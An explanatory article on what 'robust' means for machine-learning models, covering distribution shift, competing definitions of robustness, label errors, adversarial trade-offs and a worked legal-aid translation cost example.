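# Robustness as practical usefulness: machine-learning models in familiar and unfamiliar conditions

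## How a model is trained, tested and put to use

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer works out a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it. The result is a model, a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns an output, such as a label or a translation. Engineers call a model robust when, roughly, it keeps working well enough as conditions change. Whether a model counts as robust depends on how its makers measured it and on the assumptions behind the measurement, both of which stem from how models learn.

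### Learning from examples

Most predictive models come out of supervised learning. Developers collect pairs, each consisting of an input and its correct answer: an X-ray with the diagnosis, a Spanish sentence with its English translation. These pairs are the training data. The developers then choose a family of functions with adjustable numbers inside them, called parameters, and a loss function, which is a formula that puts a price on each wrong answer. Training is a search for parameter values that make the average price low. For n examples with inputs x and correct answers y, and a model f, the quantity to bring down is

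average loss = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this average is the share of wrong answers. That loss is very hard to minimise directly, so developers usually train with a smoother loss instead and hope that the number of errors falls with it.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses the perceptron, an algorithm that made the newspapers in 1958, as a simple first example of this search. The perceptron sorts inputs into two classes and begins with every parameter at zero. At each step it picks a training example at random and computes an answer. If the answer is wrong, or right by too small a margin, the algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved it; otherwise it leaves them unchanged. A shift that corrects the answer to one example can make the answer to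 another wrong, so the steps have to be repeated many times. Today's neural networks have far more parameters and use more complex arithmetic, but their training still consists of small corrections of this kind.

### Why some examples stay out of training

A low loss on the training data is weak evidence that a model will do well on new data. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a chapter of an online textbook, compares two students who prepare for an exam with papers from earlier years. One memorises every past answer, while the other has a poor memory but picks up patterns and gets about 90% right. The memoriser scores 100% if the examiners reuse old questions, but she may be unable to answer new ones, on which her classmate may well still get 90%. A model in use almost always receives inputs it didn't see in training, as in an exam with new questions.

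*Generalization*, a set of course notes from Boston University, fits polynomials of increasing order to ten training points, which lie along a wave with random noise added to each. Higher-order polynomials can bend more freely. A ninth-order polynomial passes through all ten points, so its training error is zero, but it swings wildly between them. A cubic misses most of the training points by a little but has the lowest error on new points from the same wave. The ninth-order polynomial has fitted the noise as well as the wave, a fault called overfitting.

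Developers set some of their examples aside before training starts. Once the model is trained, they run it on these held-back examples, and the share it gets wrong is called the test error. No one can observe how often the model would be wrong on an endless supply of new examples from the same source, but the test error is an estimate of that rate. Like an opinion poll result, it has a margin of error. If a model gets 50 of 1,000 held-back examples wrong, its test error is 5%, with a margin of about 1.4 percentage points either way at the 95% confidence level.

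That arithmetic holds only if the developers finalize the model before they look at the test results. The Boston University notes simulate an analyst who has 20 data points, trains on some of them and sets six aside for testing, then tries up to 50 variants of the model and reports whichever scores best on the six. Over 1,000 repetitions, the first few looks at the test data reduced the true error, because choosing among a handful of variants is real selection. After about five looks, the true error stopped falling, but the reported error continued to fall. By twenty looks, the reported error was below the level of the noise in the data, which no real model can achieve. The usual remedy is to choose among variants using a third portion of the examples, the validation set, and to use the test set only once, at the end.

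Researchers have mostly broken this rule. They post popular test sets on the internet and compete on them for years, as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* recounts. This has done less damage than statisticians might have feared, at least in image recognition, where the ranking of models on one dataset largely carried over to others. The error rates did not carry over, even between similar datasets. Test results are therefore useful for picking the better of two models, but less useful for predicting how many answers in a hundred will be wrong.

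### What the test error assumes

The technical term for a "source" in this sense is a distribution, meaning how often each kind of input, paired with its correct answer, occurs. For example, the distribution of X-rays at a children's clinic includes how many show a fracture and how many are blurred because the patient moved.

The standard assumption is that all examples, in training, testing and use, are independent and identically distributed ("i.i.d."), meaning that they are drawn independently from one distribution. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* illustrates this with an i.i.d. sample of the American electorate, made by repeatedly picking one person at random from a list of everybody eligible. Ten X-rays of one patient would not be independent, since a good deal about the other nine can be predicted from the first. Often there is no list to pick from, as with the textbook's example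 of spoken English sentences, and it is hard to say even how one would begin to sample them at random.

Deployment is the use of a finished model on real cases. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, formally defines the terms used to compare deployment with training. P(X, Y) denotes the distribution of inputs X together with correct answers Y.

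- Data are **in-distribution** when P(X, Y) is the same for them as for the training data. A model that learned to tell cats from dogs in holiday snapshots meets in-distribution data when it sorts more snapshots from the same collection.
- Data are **out-of-distribution** when P(X, Y) differs. The same model meets out-of-distribution data when someone gives it cartoons of cats and dogs.
- **Distribution shift** is the difference between the distribution in training and the one in deployment. A company that builds a search engine for the United States and then launches it in Britain has brought one about.

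The definitions cover both a change in the inputs and a change in which answers are right for them, and the label "out-of-distribution" does not specify which has happened. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning (2026)* makes the same point about software that learns by trial and error. Strictly, the label applies to a source of inputs rather than a single input, though engineers also use it loosely for one odd case of a kind that the training data lacked. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal separate four meanings of the term. They found it ambiguous enough to be risky, because people can believe they have solved the general problem when their progress holds for only one narrow sort of difference.

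The assumption matters because, without some link between the two distributions, the training data support no conclusion about deployment. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example in which the pictures stay the same but the correct label for every cat becomes "dog" and for every dog "cat". The model would then be wrong wherever it used to be right, and nobody could discover this by inspecting the pictures. Real shifts are seldom so drastic. A model trained in the standard manner sometimes performs well on out-of-distribution data, so Tamang and colleagues overstate the case when they write that it will perform poorly. But once the assumption fails, we lose the reason it gave us to expect good performance.

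The held-back examples do not reveal the problem either, because they usually come from the same collection as the training data and share its gaps. If the people compiling a set of handwriting samples throw out the illegible characters, those characters are missing from the test as well. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives a first-hand account of a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had blood from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A model could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly, since they differed in age, hormones, diet and much else unrelated to the disease. A test on held-back samples would have confirmed the excellent result, but in use the model would have had to distinguish sick older men from healthy ones. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and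 Khomh, 2024) says that models commonly do well in development and badly in deployment, and attributes this to the difficulty of building a finite dataset that represents real conditions.

### Language models and their unlisted tasks

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fit this scheme only loosely. They still learn from examples in their basic training. The input is a stretch of text, and the correct answer is whatever comes next in it. Because the text already contains the answers, developers can use enormous amounts of it without paying anyone to label it. Further training then teaches the model to follow requests. After that, users set the tasks by typing them.

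No developer could list those tasks in advance. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They sorted the conversations first by the 24 topics that OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, uses in its own reports, and then by a method that groups similar conversations without a preset list. The second method revealed uses that the official topics had hidden under generic headings, including translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. The participants were people who do paid piecework online, so the figures cannot represent whole countries, but they are ample evidence that people use one product for many purposes.

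The line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution is blurry when a model's training text comes from so much of the web, as *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) ran into the same difficulty and used a toy setting instead. It took a collection of machine-written children's stories, which should contain no typos, and added typos to a chosen percentage of the words. The misspelt stories would almost certainly be new to a model trained only on the original collection. Outsiders do not know what text a commercial model was trained on, so a high score may only mean that the training text included something close to the test.

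Broad training helps by widening the range of inputs that resemble something in the training data, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains. The task, the style of the request or the tools around the model can still change after training. No single test error covers all of a language model's uses, but an organisation can test the model for a particular use as developers always have, by gathering examples from its own work, keeping them private and counting the mistakes.

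### A translation tool in a legal-aid office

To illustrate these terms with an invented example, suppose that a legal-aid office receives 1,000 written statements a month from its clients, 900 in Spanish and 100 in Pashto, and uses a machine to translate them into English. The machine's training data and test data also contained nine Spanish statements for every Pashto one.

A sentence can have many acceptable translations, so the office counts only material errors. These are errors that change a fact that could affect a decision, such as the year of an arrest. Clumsy phrasing does not count.

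| Language | Statements a month | Share with a material error | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 900 | 2% | 18 |
| Pashto | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Both together | 1,000 | 3.8% | 38 |

The machine costs $1 a statement. A human translator costs $100 and makes material errors in 1% of statements.

As long as the statements keep coming from the same distribution as the test data, 3.8% is a sound forecast of the office's overall rate of materially wrong statements. The monthly count would vary by chance, but would nearly always fall between 26 and 50. No individual client faces a 3.8% risk, because that figure averages a 2% rate for Spanish speakers, who give 90% of the statements, with a 20% rate for Pashto speakers, who give the other 10%.

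Dari and Pashto are the two most widely spoken languages of Afghanistan, so an office with Pashto-speaking clients could easily receive a statement in Dari. Neither the training data nor the test data contained any Dari statements, so they are out-of-distribution for this machine, and the 3.8% does not apply to them, even as a rough guide. The machine might make material errors in 5% of them or in 60%, and the test results would be the same.

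## What engineers mean by a robust model

Engineers commonly use "robust" to mean roughly that a model is useful, not that it is perfect. But there is no single agreed definition, and some researchers use the word in a sense that lets a useless model count as robust. This is partly because statisticians and software engineers had each used the word for decades, with different meanings, before machine-learning researchers adopted it.

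### Two older meanings

In the summer of 1947 George Box, then a statistics student, took a job in a laboratory near Manchester that tested rubber and plastics. As Box recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1981), the usual methods for comparing materials assumed that measurement errors were independent of one another and followed the normal distribution, or bell curve. Neither assumption looked true there. A sample breaks at its weakest link, so breaking strengths need not follow a bell curve, and repeated measurements of wear on one sample are almost bound to be related. Box investigated how much this mattered and found that errors that weren't normal had fairly little effect on tests that compare averages, but tests that compare spreads were extremely sensitive to them. By Box's account, his 1953 paper on this difference was the first to use "robust" to mean insensitive to violations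 of assumptions.

Box returned to the subject in 1979 with a general definition, which Ladkin (2020) quotes in *Robustness of software*. He defined robustness as the property of a procedure that makes its answers insensitive to departures "of a kind which occur in practice" from ideal assumptions. The same paper contains his best-known line, that all models are wrong but some are useful. If every model rests on assumptions that are false in some respect, one can only ask for answers that change little when those assumptions fail. Schofield, in *Robustness in statistical modelling*, defines a robust procedure as one that is still useful when its assumptions don't hold.

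Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), who work on model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, also start from Box's definition in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*. For a machine-learning model, the main departure to worry about is distribution shift.

Software engineers use "robustness" in a narrower sense. The joint vocabulary of three standards bodies, ISO/IEC/IEEE (2017), defines it as the degree to which a system or component can function correctly given invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions. The wording dates back at least to a 1990 IEEE standard. Ladkin explains "invalid" with a hospital database of body temperatures. A reading of 50°C is invalid because no living patient could have it, and well-made software will reject it. If a nurse measures 38°C and types 36, the entry is wrong but valid, and the software will accept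 it. Programmers have techniques that guarantee a program will never fail on an invalid input, but a program that is perfectly robust in this sense can still store wrong temperatures.

The software definition doesn't cover much of what goes wrong with machine learning. A Dari statement is valid text in much the same alphabet as a Pashto one, and the legal-aid office's machine might well accept it and return fluent English. The only problem is that the training data contained nothing like it.

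Loose use of the word has done harm. In 2010, prosecutors in England tried Seema Misra, who ran a post office, over discrepancies in accounts kept on the Post Office's Horizon computer system. The prosecutors conceded that Horizon wasn't perfect but called it robust, and according to Ladkin, neither the lawyers nor the judge defined the term. Misra went to prison. A civil judgment in 2019 found that Horizon had produced transactions that never took place, and the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021. Ladkin points out that the prosecution's argument closely resembled Box's idea, but that the idea did not apply to Horizon. An estimate in a scientific model can be slightly off and still be useful, whereas an accounting system has to record a sale of £31.34 as £31.34.

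### The four parts of a robustness claim

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, tried to find one structure behind the many uses of the word in machine learning. A coffee machine that people call robust seems to have the property all by itself, they observe, but nobody can check the claim without knowing what might happen to the machine. They therefore build the definition from four parts:

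- the **target**, which is the thing that should stay stable;
- the **modifier**, which is the thing that changes;
- the **domain**, which is the range of changes that the claim covers;
- the **tolerance**, which is how far the target may move.

The target is robust to the modifier if no change of the modifier within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. With T for the target, M for the modifier, D for the domain and α for the tolerance, the condition is

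d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α for every m in D

Here d is the distance between two values of the target. The notation do(M) = m comes from research on causation and means that someone sets the modifier to the value m. It is enough that the target would stay within the tolerance if someone did this, even if nobody ever does.

For the translation tool, the office might fill in the parts like this:

| Part | Translation tool |
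|---|---|
| Target | Share of all statements with a material error (3.8% in testing) |
| Modifier | Share of statements that are in Pashto (10% in testing) |
| Domain | Any Pashto share from 0% to 20%, the rest being Spanish |
| Tolerance | 2 percentage points |

This calculation assumes that the error rate stays at 2% for Spanish statements and 20% for Pashto ones. If Pashto rises to 20% of the 1,000 monthly statements, we can expect material errors in 16 of the 800 Spanish statements and 40 of the 200 Pashto ones. The overall rate is then 5.6%, 1.8 points above the rate in testing. With no Pashto, the rate is 2%, 1.8 points below the rate in testing. Any share in between changes the rate by less, so the claim is true. If the office widens the domain to 30% Pashto, the rate reaches 7.4% and the claim becomes false.

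The formula counts any change in performance, even an improvement, so a machine that made far fewer mistakes in an all-Spanish month could fail to qualify as robust. Ben Braiek and Khomh, who restate the definition for engineers, count only losses of performance, which is the more sensible rule for anyone who has to use the model.

A claim that omits any of the four parts can't be tested. Suppose the office is told only that its machine is "robust to changes in the mix of languages", with no target. As the share of Pashto rises from 10% to 30%, the overall error rate nearly doubles, but the rate for Pashto speakers stays at 20%. A tester who measured the overall rate would report a failure, while one who measured the rate for Pashto speakers would report a success, and both measurements would be correct. If the modifier is missing, testers don't know whether to vary the language, the length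 of the statements or the quality of the scans.

A claim without a domain covers every possible change, and every model fails it because performance always drops on some distributions. Yet according to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on the European Union's AI Act, the existing standard for assessing neural networks describes robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". No useful model could satisfy that literally. Without a tolerance, testers could measure a rise from 3.8% to 4.1% but could not decide whether the machine had passed.

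Someone has to choose these parts, because the mathematics doesn't determine them. In *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) compare a cleaning robot in an apartment with one in a park, which needs a far wider domain because it has to cope with weather, seasons and rough ground. Likewise, they would test a chatbot on misspellings, dialects and varied grammar as well as on held-back examples. Nobody can foresee every change, so Ben Braiek and Khomh recommend artificially distorting the test data to stand in for unforeseen changes.

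The tolerance depends mainly on how much harm a mistake can do. Freiesleben and Grote would set a much lower tolerance for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that filters out emails from fraudulent academic publishers. Tan and colleagues make a similar comparison between two uses of an essay-scoring program. A slight inaccuracy does little damage when the program comments on ungraded homework, but it can keep a student out of university when the program marks a national exam.

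Some recent work follows this pattern. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026), for example, the central question is whether performance stays within an acceptable tolerance under specified changes of input. Usage elsewhere still varies. The entry *Robustness (glossary)* in SEBoK, a systems-engineering reference work, gives three definitions. One requires a system to withstand outside pressures without any degradation, while another requires only that it resist degradation.

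*Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026) reviews models that predict when machines will wear out. Some of the studies it covers tested robustness by adding noise to the data, one measured how much errors varied across types of battery, and another counted the false alarms avoided on a single turbine with one documented fault. Because the studies assessed robustness in such different ways, the reviewers could not combine the results into an overall assessment.

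### Accuracy, generalization, uncertainty and attack

Robustness is easy to confuse with related terms such as accuracy. Accuracy is the share of right answers under one set of conditions, whereas robustness describes how that share, or some other target, changes over a range of conditions.

Generalization, in its narrow sense, means doing well on new in-distribution examples. Many researchers also speak of out-of-distribution generalization, which sounds like robustness. Freiesleben and Grote object that this phrase doesn't specify which distributions the model must handle or how large a drop in performance is acceptable. Authors also disagree about how generalization relates to robustness. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) makes good performance on in-distribution data one part of robustness, while Freiesleben and Grote treat it as something a model needs before it is worth asking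 whether the model is robust.

Estimates of uncertainty weigh each possibility by how likely it is, whereas a claim of robustness must hold for every case in its domain, however unlikely. If the office expects Pashto to make up 30% of statements in one month out of a hundred and 10% in all the others, the expected error rate is 3.84%, hardly different from before. But a claim of robustness with a 2-point tolerance still fails if its domain includes that one month. Uncertainty estimates are more helpful for single cases. If a model reports low confidence in a translation, the office has a reason to have a person check it, whatever the average error rate.

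Another kind of robustness is resistance to attack, which researchers call adversarial robustness. An attacker can make a model label a photograph of a harmless mole as malignant by adding noise too faint for people to see. Many papers on robustness deal only with attacks, which are also the basis of a serious objection to judging models by their usefulness in ordinary conditions. Freiesleben and Grote classify adversarial robustness as one sub-type of robustness, in which somebody hostile controls the modifier. It matters a great deal for driverless cars and hardly at all for an epidemiologist estimating the spread of a virus. The computer scientist Andrew Ng reports in *Why AI Projects Fail, Part 3*, an open letter to readers, that most of the robustness problems he sees in practice involve no attacker.

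### Stability and usefulness

Box's definition requires answers that are insensitive to change, and Schofield's requires a procedure that is still useful. A model that meets one definition usually meets the other, but three invented models show how a model can meet one without meeting the other. The last column of the table gives a robustness score that Ben Braiek and Khomh describe, which is the accuracy after a change divided by the accuracy before it. The closer the score is to 1, the more robust the model.

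| Model | Accuracy before the change | Accuracy after | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre everywhere | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Excellent, then good | 99% | 90% | 0.91 |
| Answers "yes" to every yes-or-no question | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

The excellent model comes last, although it is right far more often than the others both before and after the change. Other things being equal, anyone choosing among the three would pick it. Freiesleben and Grote's formula doesn't favor it either. With a tolerance of 5 points, the mediocre model passes and the excellent one fails. With a tolerance of 10 points, both pass, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

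The model that always answers "yes" has steady accuracy only because half of the correct answers are "yes" both before and after the change. If that share fell to 20%, so would its accuracy. Its predictions would still never change, so the model is perfectly robust in its predictions but possibly quite fragile in its accuracy.

Some measures of robustness track how much a model's predictions change. Prakash R and colleagues nudge each input slightly, many times over, and record how far the model's predictions move from its original one. They don't use the correct answers, so a model that always gives the same answer would get a perfect score. They recognise this danger and add that a good model should respond to large changes in important inputs. One that doesn't is "flat" and may have learned too little. *Lost in Vagueness* sums up the intuition behind many definitions as small changes of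 input causing small changes of output. But a translation model should sometimes respond to a small change with a large one. Adding "not" to "I was arrested", for example, ought to reverse the meaning of the translation.

Something similar happens with real models. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, tested the kind of program a driverless car needs to predict where road users will go. In one experiment they set aside the 15% of traffic scenes with the most background road users (those with no bearing on the car's decisions) and deleted these road users. Ideally, the predictions would have stayed the same. For comparison, they included a naive predictor that uses no information about the map or other traffic.

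The naive predictor scored 0.954 for stability, higher than three of the four serious models, including Wayformer at 0.917. But Wayformer scored 3.103 for quality, relative to the naive predictor's score of 1. Navarro and colleagues note that a weak predictor's performance may drop little because it was already poor.

Their figures also show that the stability ranking depends on whether the change in error is measured as a percentage or in metres. One of their measures of error is the gap between a road user's true final position and the nearest of the model's six guesses. From the familiar scenes to the altered ones, the naive predictor's average gap grew from 11.4 to 12.8 metres, or 12%, while Wayformer's grew from 2.4 to 2.9 metres, or 21%.

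Some researchers accept that a bad model can be robust. In *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, a survey of research on image recognition, Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call robustness "orthogonal to performance". They consider a model robust even if it does very poorly in both training and testing, because only consistency counts. They don't quite keep to this in their formulas, which assign a utility to accurate predictions and require that it not fall below zero after a shift, making robustness depend partly on usefulness.

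Freiesleben and Grote, by contrast, make good in-distribution performance a necessary condition for robustness. If a model does badly on familiar data, they write, "robustness is the least of its problems". Ben Braiek and Khomh adopt the same condition. The formula doesn't include this condition, however, so the mediocre model still satisfies the formula and fails only the separate requirement.

Consistency means that a model will do as well in use as it did in the test. Developers need to know this to forecast error rates or to find out which changes make a model perform worse. The stricter reading comes closer to establishing whether the model will be good enough to use, because a high starting level and a small permitted loss together guarantee a minimum level of performance. If the translation tool's error rate starts at 3.8% and may rise by at most 2 points, it stays at or below 5.8%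 across the whole domain. Whether the office could accept that rate depends on what it would otherwise do with the statements.

Engineers mostly have this practical question in mind, and Ng's letters are about what happens when they forget it. In *High Test-Set Accuracy Is Not Enough*, a product manager complains that a model doesn't work for the application, and the engineer can only repeat that it did well on the test set. Ng replies that the engineer's job is to solve the actual problem. A model that tests well may fail to do that because of distribution shift, but Ng also gives reasons that don't involve shift. Some inputs matter more than others. For example, people forgive a search engine for mediocre results on apple pie recipes, but a person who types "youtube" wants one particular site. A good average can also hide poor results for one group, as the 3.8% average does for the office's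 Pashto speakers.

Ng's main example of the gap between a model and a working product is medical. Several research groups, including his own, had built models that matched radiologists at reading X-rays and other medical images. He argues that when the training and test images both come from a top hospital, the result may not carry over to an older hospital with older machines and less well-trained technicians. The model would probably miss conditions it used to catch and report others that weren't present. He adds that a human radiologist could walk over to the older hospital and still diagnose well.

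## Why the standard is usefulness and not perfection

Few applications, if any, need a perfectly stable model, according to Freiesleben and Grote. The argument for accepting less is that some errors are impossible to remove, no model does well on every distribution, extra robustness can reduce accuracy and cost money, and an imperfect tool can still be better than the alternative. The comparison with the alternative matters most, because even the best possible model may not be good enough to use.

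### Errors that no model can remove

Some inputs don't contain enough information to determine the right answer. The Spanish sentence "Llegó en marzo" can mean "he arrived in March" or "she arrived in March". Suppose a client's statement gives no other clue, and "she" is right in 70% of statements like it. A translator who has to choose will be right most often by writing "she", but will still be wrong 30% of the time, and more training can't lower that rate.

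Statisticians call the lowest error rate that any model could reach on a given distribution the Bayes error. For questions with two possible answers, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, write it as

Bayes error = average over all inputs x of min(η(x), 1 − η(x))

Here η(x) is the probability that the first answer is correct for input x. The ambiguous sentence has an η of 0.7, so it contributes 0.3 to the average. An input with only one possible answer contributes nothing.

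People can mistake their own difficulties for this floor. One way to estimate it is to have many people label the same input and measure how often they disagree. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, this method put the floor above the error rate of a real model, which was wrong on only 0.05% of the pictures. Ushio and colleagues attribute this to a difference in labelling. The original labels were in effect assigned before the photographs were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the people who disagreed had seen only the shrunken versions. The floor also changes when the input does, as when a translator can phone the client to ask who arrived in March instead of guessing.

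A separate problem is that some test labels are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used test sets. A program picked out examples whose labels looked implausible to a trained model, and five paid workers then checked each one, or a sample where there were too many. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers accepted it. By this method, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of quick sketches. ImageNet, a large set of photographs, had 2,916 wrong labels among 50,000. Most workers agreed on a better label for 1,428 of these. For the rest, the workers saw both the labelled object and the suggested alternative, saw neither, or couldn't agree.

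That count is a minimum, since the workers saw only what the program had flagged. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used a newer relabelling of all 50,000 images, which put the share of wrong labels at 11.1%. An older relabelling put it at 15.7%, and for 14% of the images the two disagree about whether the label is right. Guo also looked at the 1,892 images that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Among those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were plain failures by the models, with a correct label and one labelled object.

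Tests of language models have the same fault. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) finds wrong answers in the keys of well-known tests and in later tests that copied them. It also describes questions with no single best answer, for example because two options are identical.

A wrong label makes a right answer count as an error. A model that scored 100% on ImageNet's original labels would have to repeat more than 5,000 labelling mistakes, so a perfect score would be suspicious. Northcutt and colleagues saw a milder version of this in larger models, which matched the wrong label on mislabelled images more often than smaller models did, and the corrected label less often. But people can correct the labels, so label errors don't show that a perfect model is impossible.

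Some errors are unavoidable, but this justifies fewer mistakes than people might hope. On some tasks, the unavoidable error rate is a few in ten thousand or lower. In the legal-aid office, human translators make material errors in 1% of statements, so at least half of the machine's 2% error rate on Spanish is avoidable, as is nearly all of its 20% error rate on Pashto.

### No model suits every distribution

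People often support this premise with the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains the idea with an example about oatmeal. On three mornings in a row, somebody predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the mornings before. There are eight possible histories, from three tasty bowls to three bad ones.

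The rule "always predict tasty" makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories and three mistakes in one history. On average it is wrong half the time. All 128 possible rules have exactly the same spread, including "predict the same as yesterday, starting with tasty", which seems more sensible.

The result depends on giving all eight histories equal weight. After two tasty mornings, a tasty third and a bad third are then equally likely. Nobody could learn from experience in such a world, so we can conclude little about ours from all rules doing equally well there. Wolpert wrote that he was not claiming that all algorithms are equivalent in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker claim that doesn't need the equal weights. For every algorithm that learns from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly while another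 algorithm does well.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, add evidence that real data are unlike the random histories. A long list of coin tosses is almost always impossible to compress, meaning that no computer program much shorter than the list can reproduce it. They used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, which would almost never be possible if the labels were random. They also trained networks designed for pictures on tables about advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged as images, and the networks still learned to predict. Real problems seem to share enough structure for one method to do well on many of them.

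These theorems are about methods of learning, while an engineer who worries about deployment has one finished model. Goldblum and colleagues point out that failure on out-of-distribution inputs is a separate issue. For a finished model, the example of swapped cat and dog labels in *Dive into Deep Learning* is enough to show that it can't be perfect under every distribution. The model's error rates before and after the swap always add up to 100%, so it can't do well on both distributions.

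A critic can fairly reply that nobody will ever encounter the swapped distribution. The argument shows why a robustness claim needs a domain, but it doesn't show that a particular, realistic shift will do harm. The office would have to test whether a machine trained on Spanish and Pashto can handle Dari.

### What extra robustness costs

The best-known argument that robustness reduces accuracy is about resistance to attack. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an invented task in which a model has to tell two classes apart. One feature points to the right class 95% of the time. Many other features are each barely better than chance, but their average points to the right class more than 99% of the time, so an ordinary model relies on the average. An attacker who can change every feature slightly can shift all the weak features toward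 the wrong class, which reduces the model's accuracy to below 1%. The strong feature is too large for the attacker to reverse, so a model that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

They proved that no model can escape this trade-off on their task. If a model is wrong on a share δ of ordinary examples, then

accuracy under attack ≤ 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) × δ = 19δ

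In this setting, a model that is right 99% of the time on ordinary examples is right at most 19% of the time under attack. To do better than 95% on ordinary examples, a model has to follow the weak features when the strong feature is wrong. An attacker can then change the weak features so that the model gets an example wrong even when the strong feature is right.

The trade-off between accuracy and robustness may not be inherent in real data. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measures four image datasets and finds that the classes are far enough apart for a model to be both accurate and robust in principle. On this account, the trade-off comes from the training methods.

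Better methods have narrowed the gap only slowly. The usual approach, adversarial training, attacks the model while it is learning and corrects it on the attacked examples. On CIFAR-10, the best models were already right on nearly 100% of ordinary pictures when *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) set a record of 74% under attack, with each colour value changed by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. The paper projected that with larger models and more data the figure would level off at about 90%. From a small test with human volunteers, it estimated that people would level off near 90% too, because the attack alters roughly a tenth of the pictures so much that the original label no longer fits. Part of the shortfall was therefore a fault in the test, like ImageNet's wrong labels. But even reaching human-level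 performance with the methods of the time would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 high-end chips.

More recently, *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) improved both kinds of accuracy at once over standard adversarial training. With a small network on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 82.9% to 83.7% on ordinary pictures and from 46.7% to 47.9% under the strongest attack. Those gains are small, and the paper still describes the trade-off as an obstacle to using such models in practice.

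Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, tested how typing errors affect older translation models, each trained for a single pair of languages, and newer, more general ones. They swapped neighbouring letters in a growing share of the words and fitted a straight line to the fall in quality. From English into French, the older model and GPT-3.5 did about equally well on clean text, scoring 87.7 and 88.8. According to the fitted lines, a swap in every word would lower the older model's score by 71 points and GPT-3.5's by about 4. The score of NLLB, a newer model whose design is public, would fall by 22, although its makers used no special technique for robustness.

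Here robustness increased with no loss of accuracy on clean text. Peters and Martins can't say exactly why, since another model, similar in size and breadth to a smaller version of NLLB, did nearly as badly as the old one. They also warn that deliberately training a model on misspelt text can make it worse on clean text.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each step of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step. Their record model also learned from 300 million artificial pictures, compared with 50,000 in the original training set. In *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) put the total at 100 to more than 1,000 times the computation of ordinary training. A buyer who wants resistance to attack should expect to pay for it, but one who only wants a translator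 that can cope with typos may get that free with a newer model.

### When an imperfect tool is the better choice

None of this shows that a flawed model is good enough. For that, the office has to compare the machine with a human translator, and it can do so with a simple rule. Let C be the average cost of a statement with a material error, counting the harm to everyone. The office should use the machine when

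machine's price + machine's error rate × C < human's price + human's error rate × C

The machine costs $1 a statement and the human $100. If C is $5,000, the sums come out like this:

| Language | Machine | Human | Machine wins if C is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | $1 + 2% × $5,000 = $101 | $100 + 1% × $5,000 = $150 | $9,900 |
| Pashto | $1 + 20% × $5,000 = $1,001 | $100 + 1% × $5,000 = $150 | about $521 |

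The last column is the difference in price divided by the difference in error rates, which is $99 / 0.01 for Spanish and $99 / 0.19 for Pashto. The human is more accurate in both languages, but at this value of C the machine is the better choice for Spanish.

An office that used only the average error rate of 3.8% would calculate that the machine costs $191 a statement, compared with $150 for a human translator. It would therefore stop using the machine and spend $150,000 a month, whereas using the machine for Spanish and human translators for Pashto would cost $105,900.

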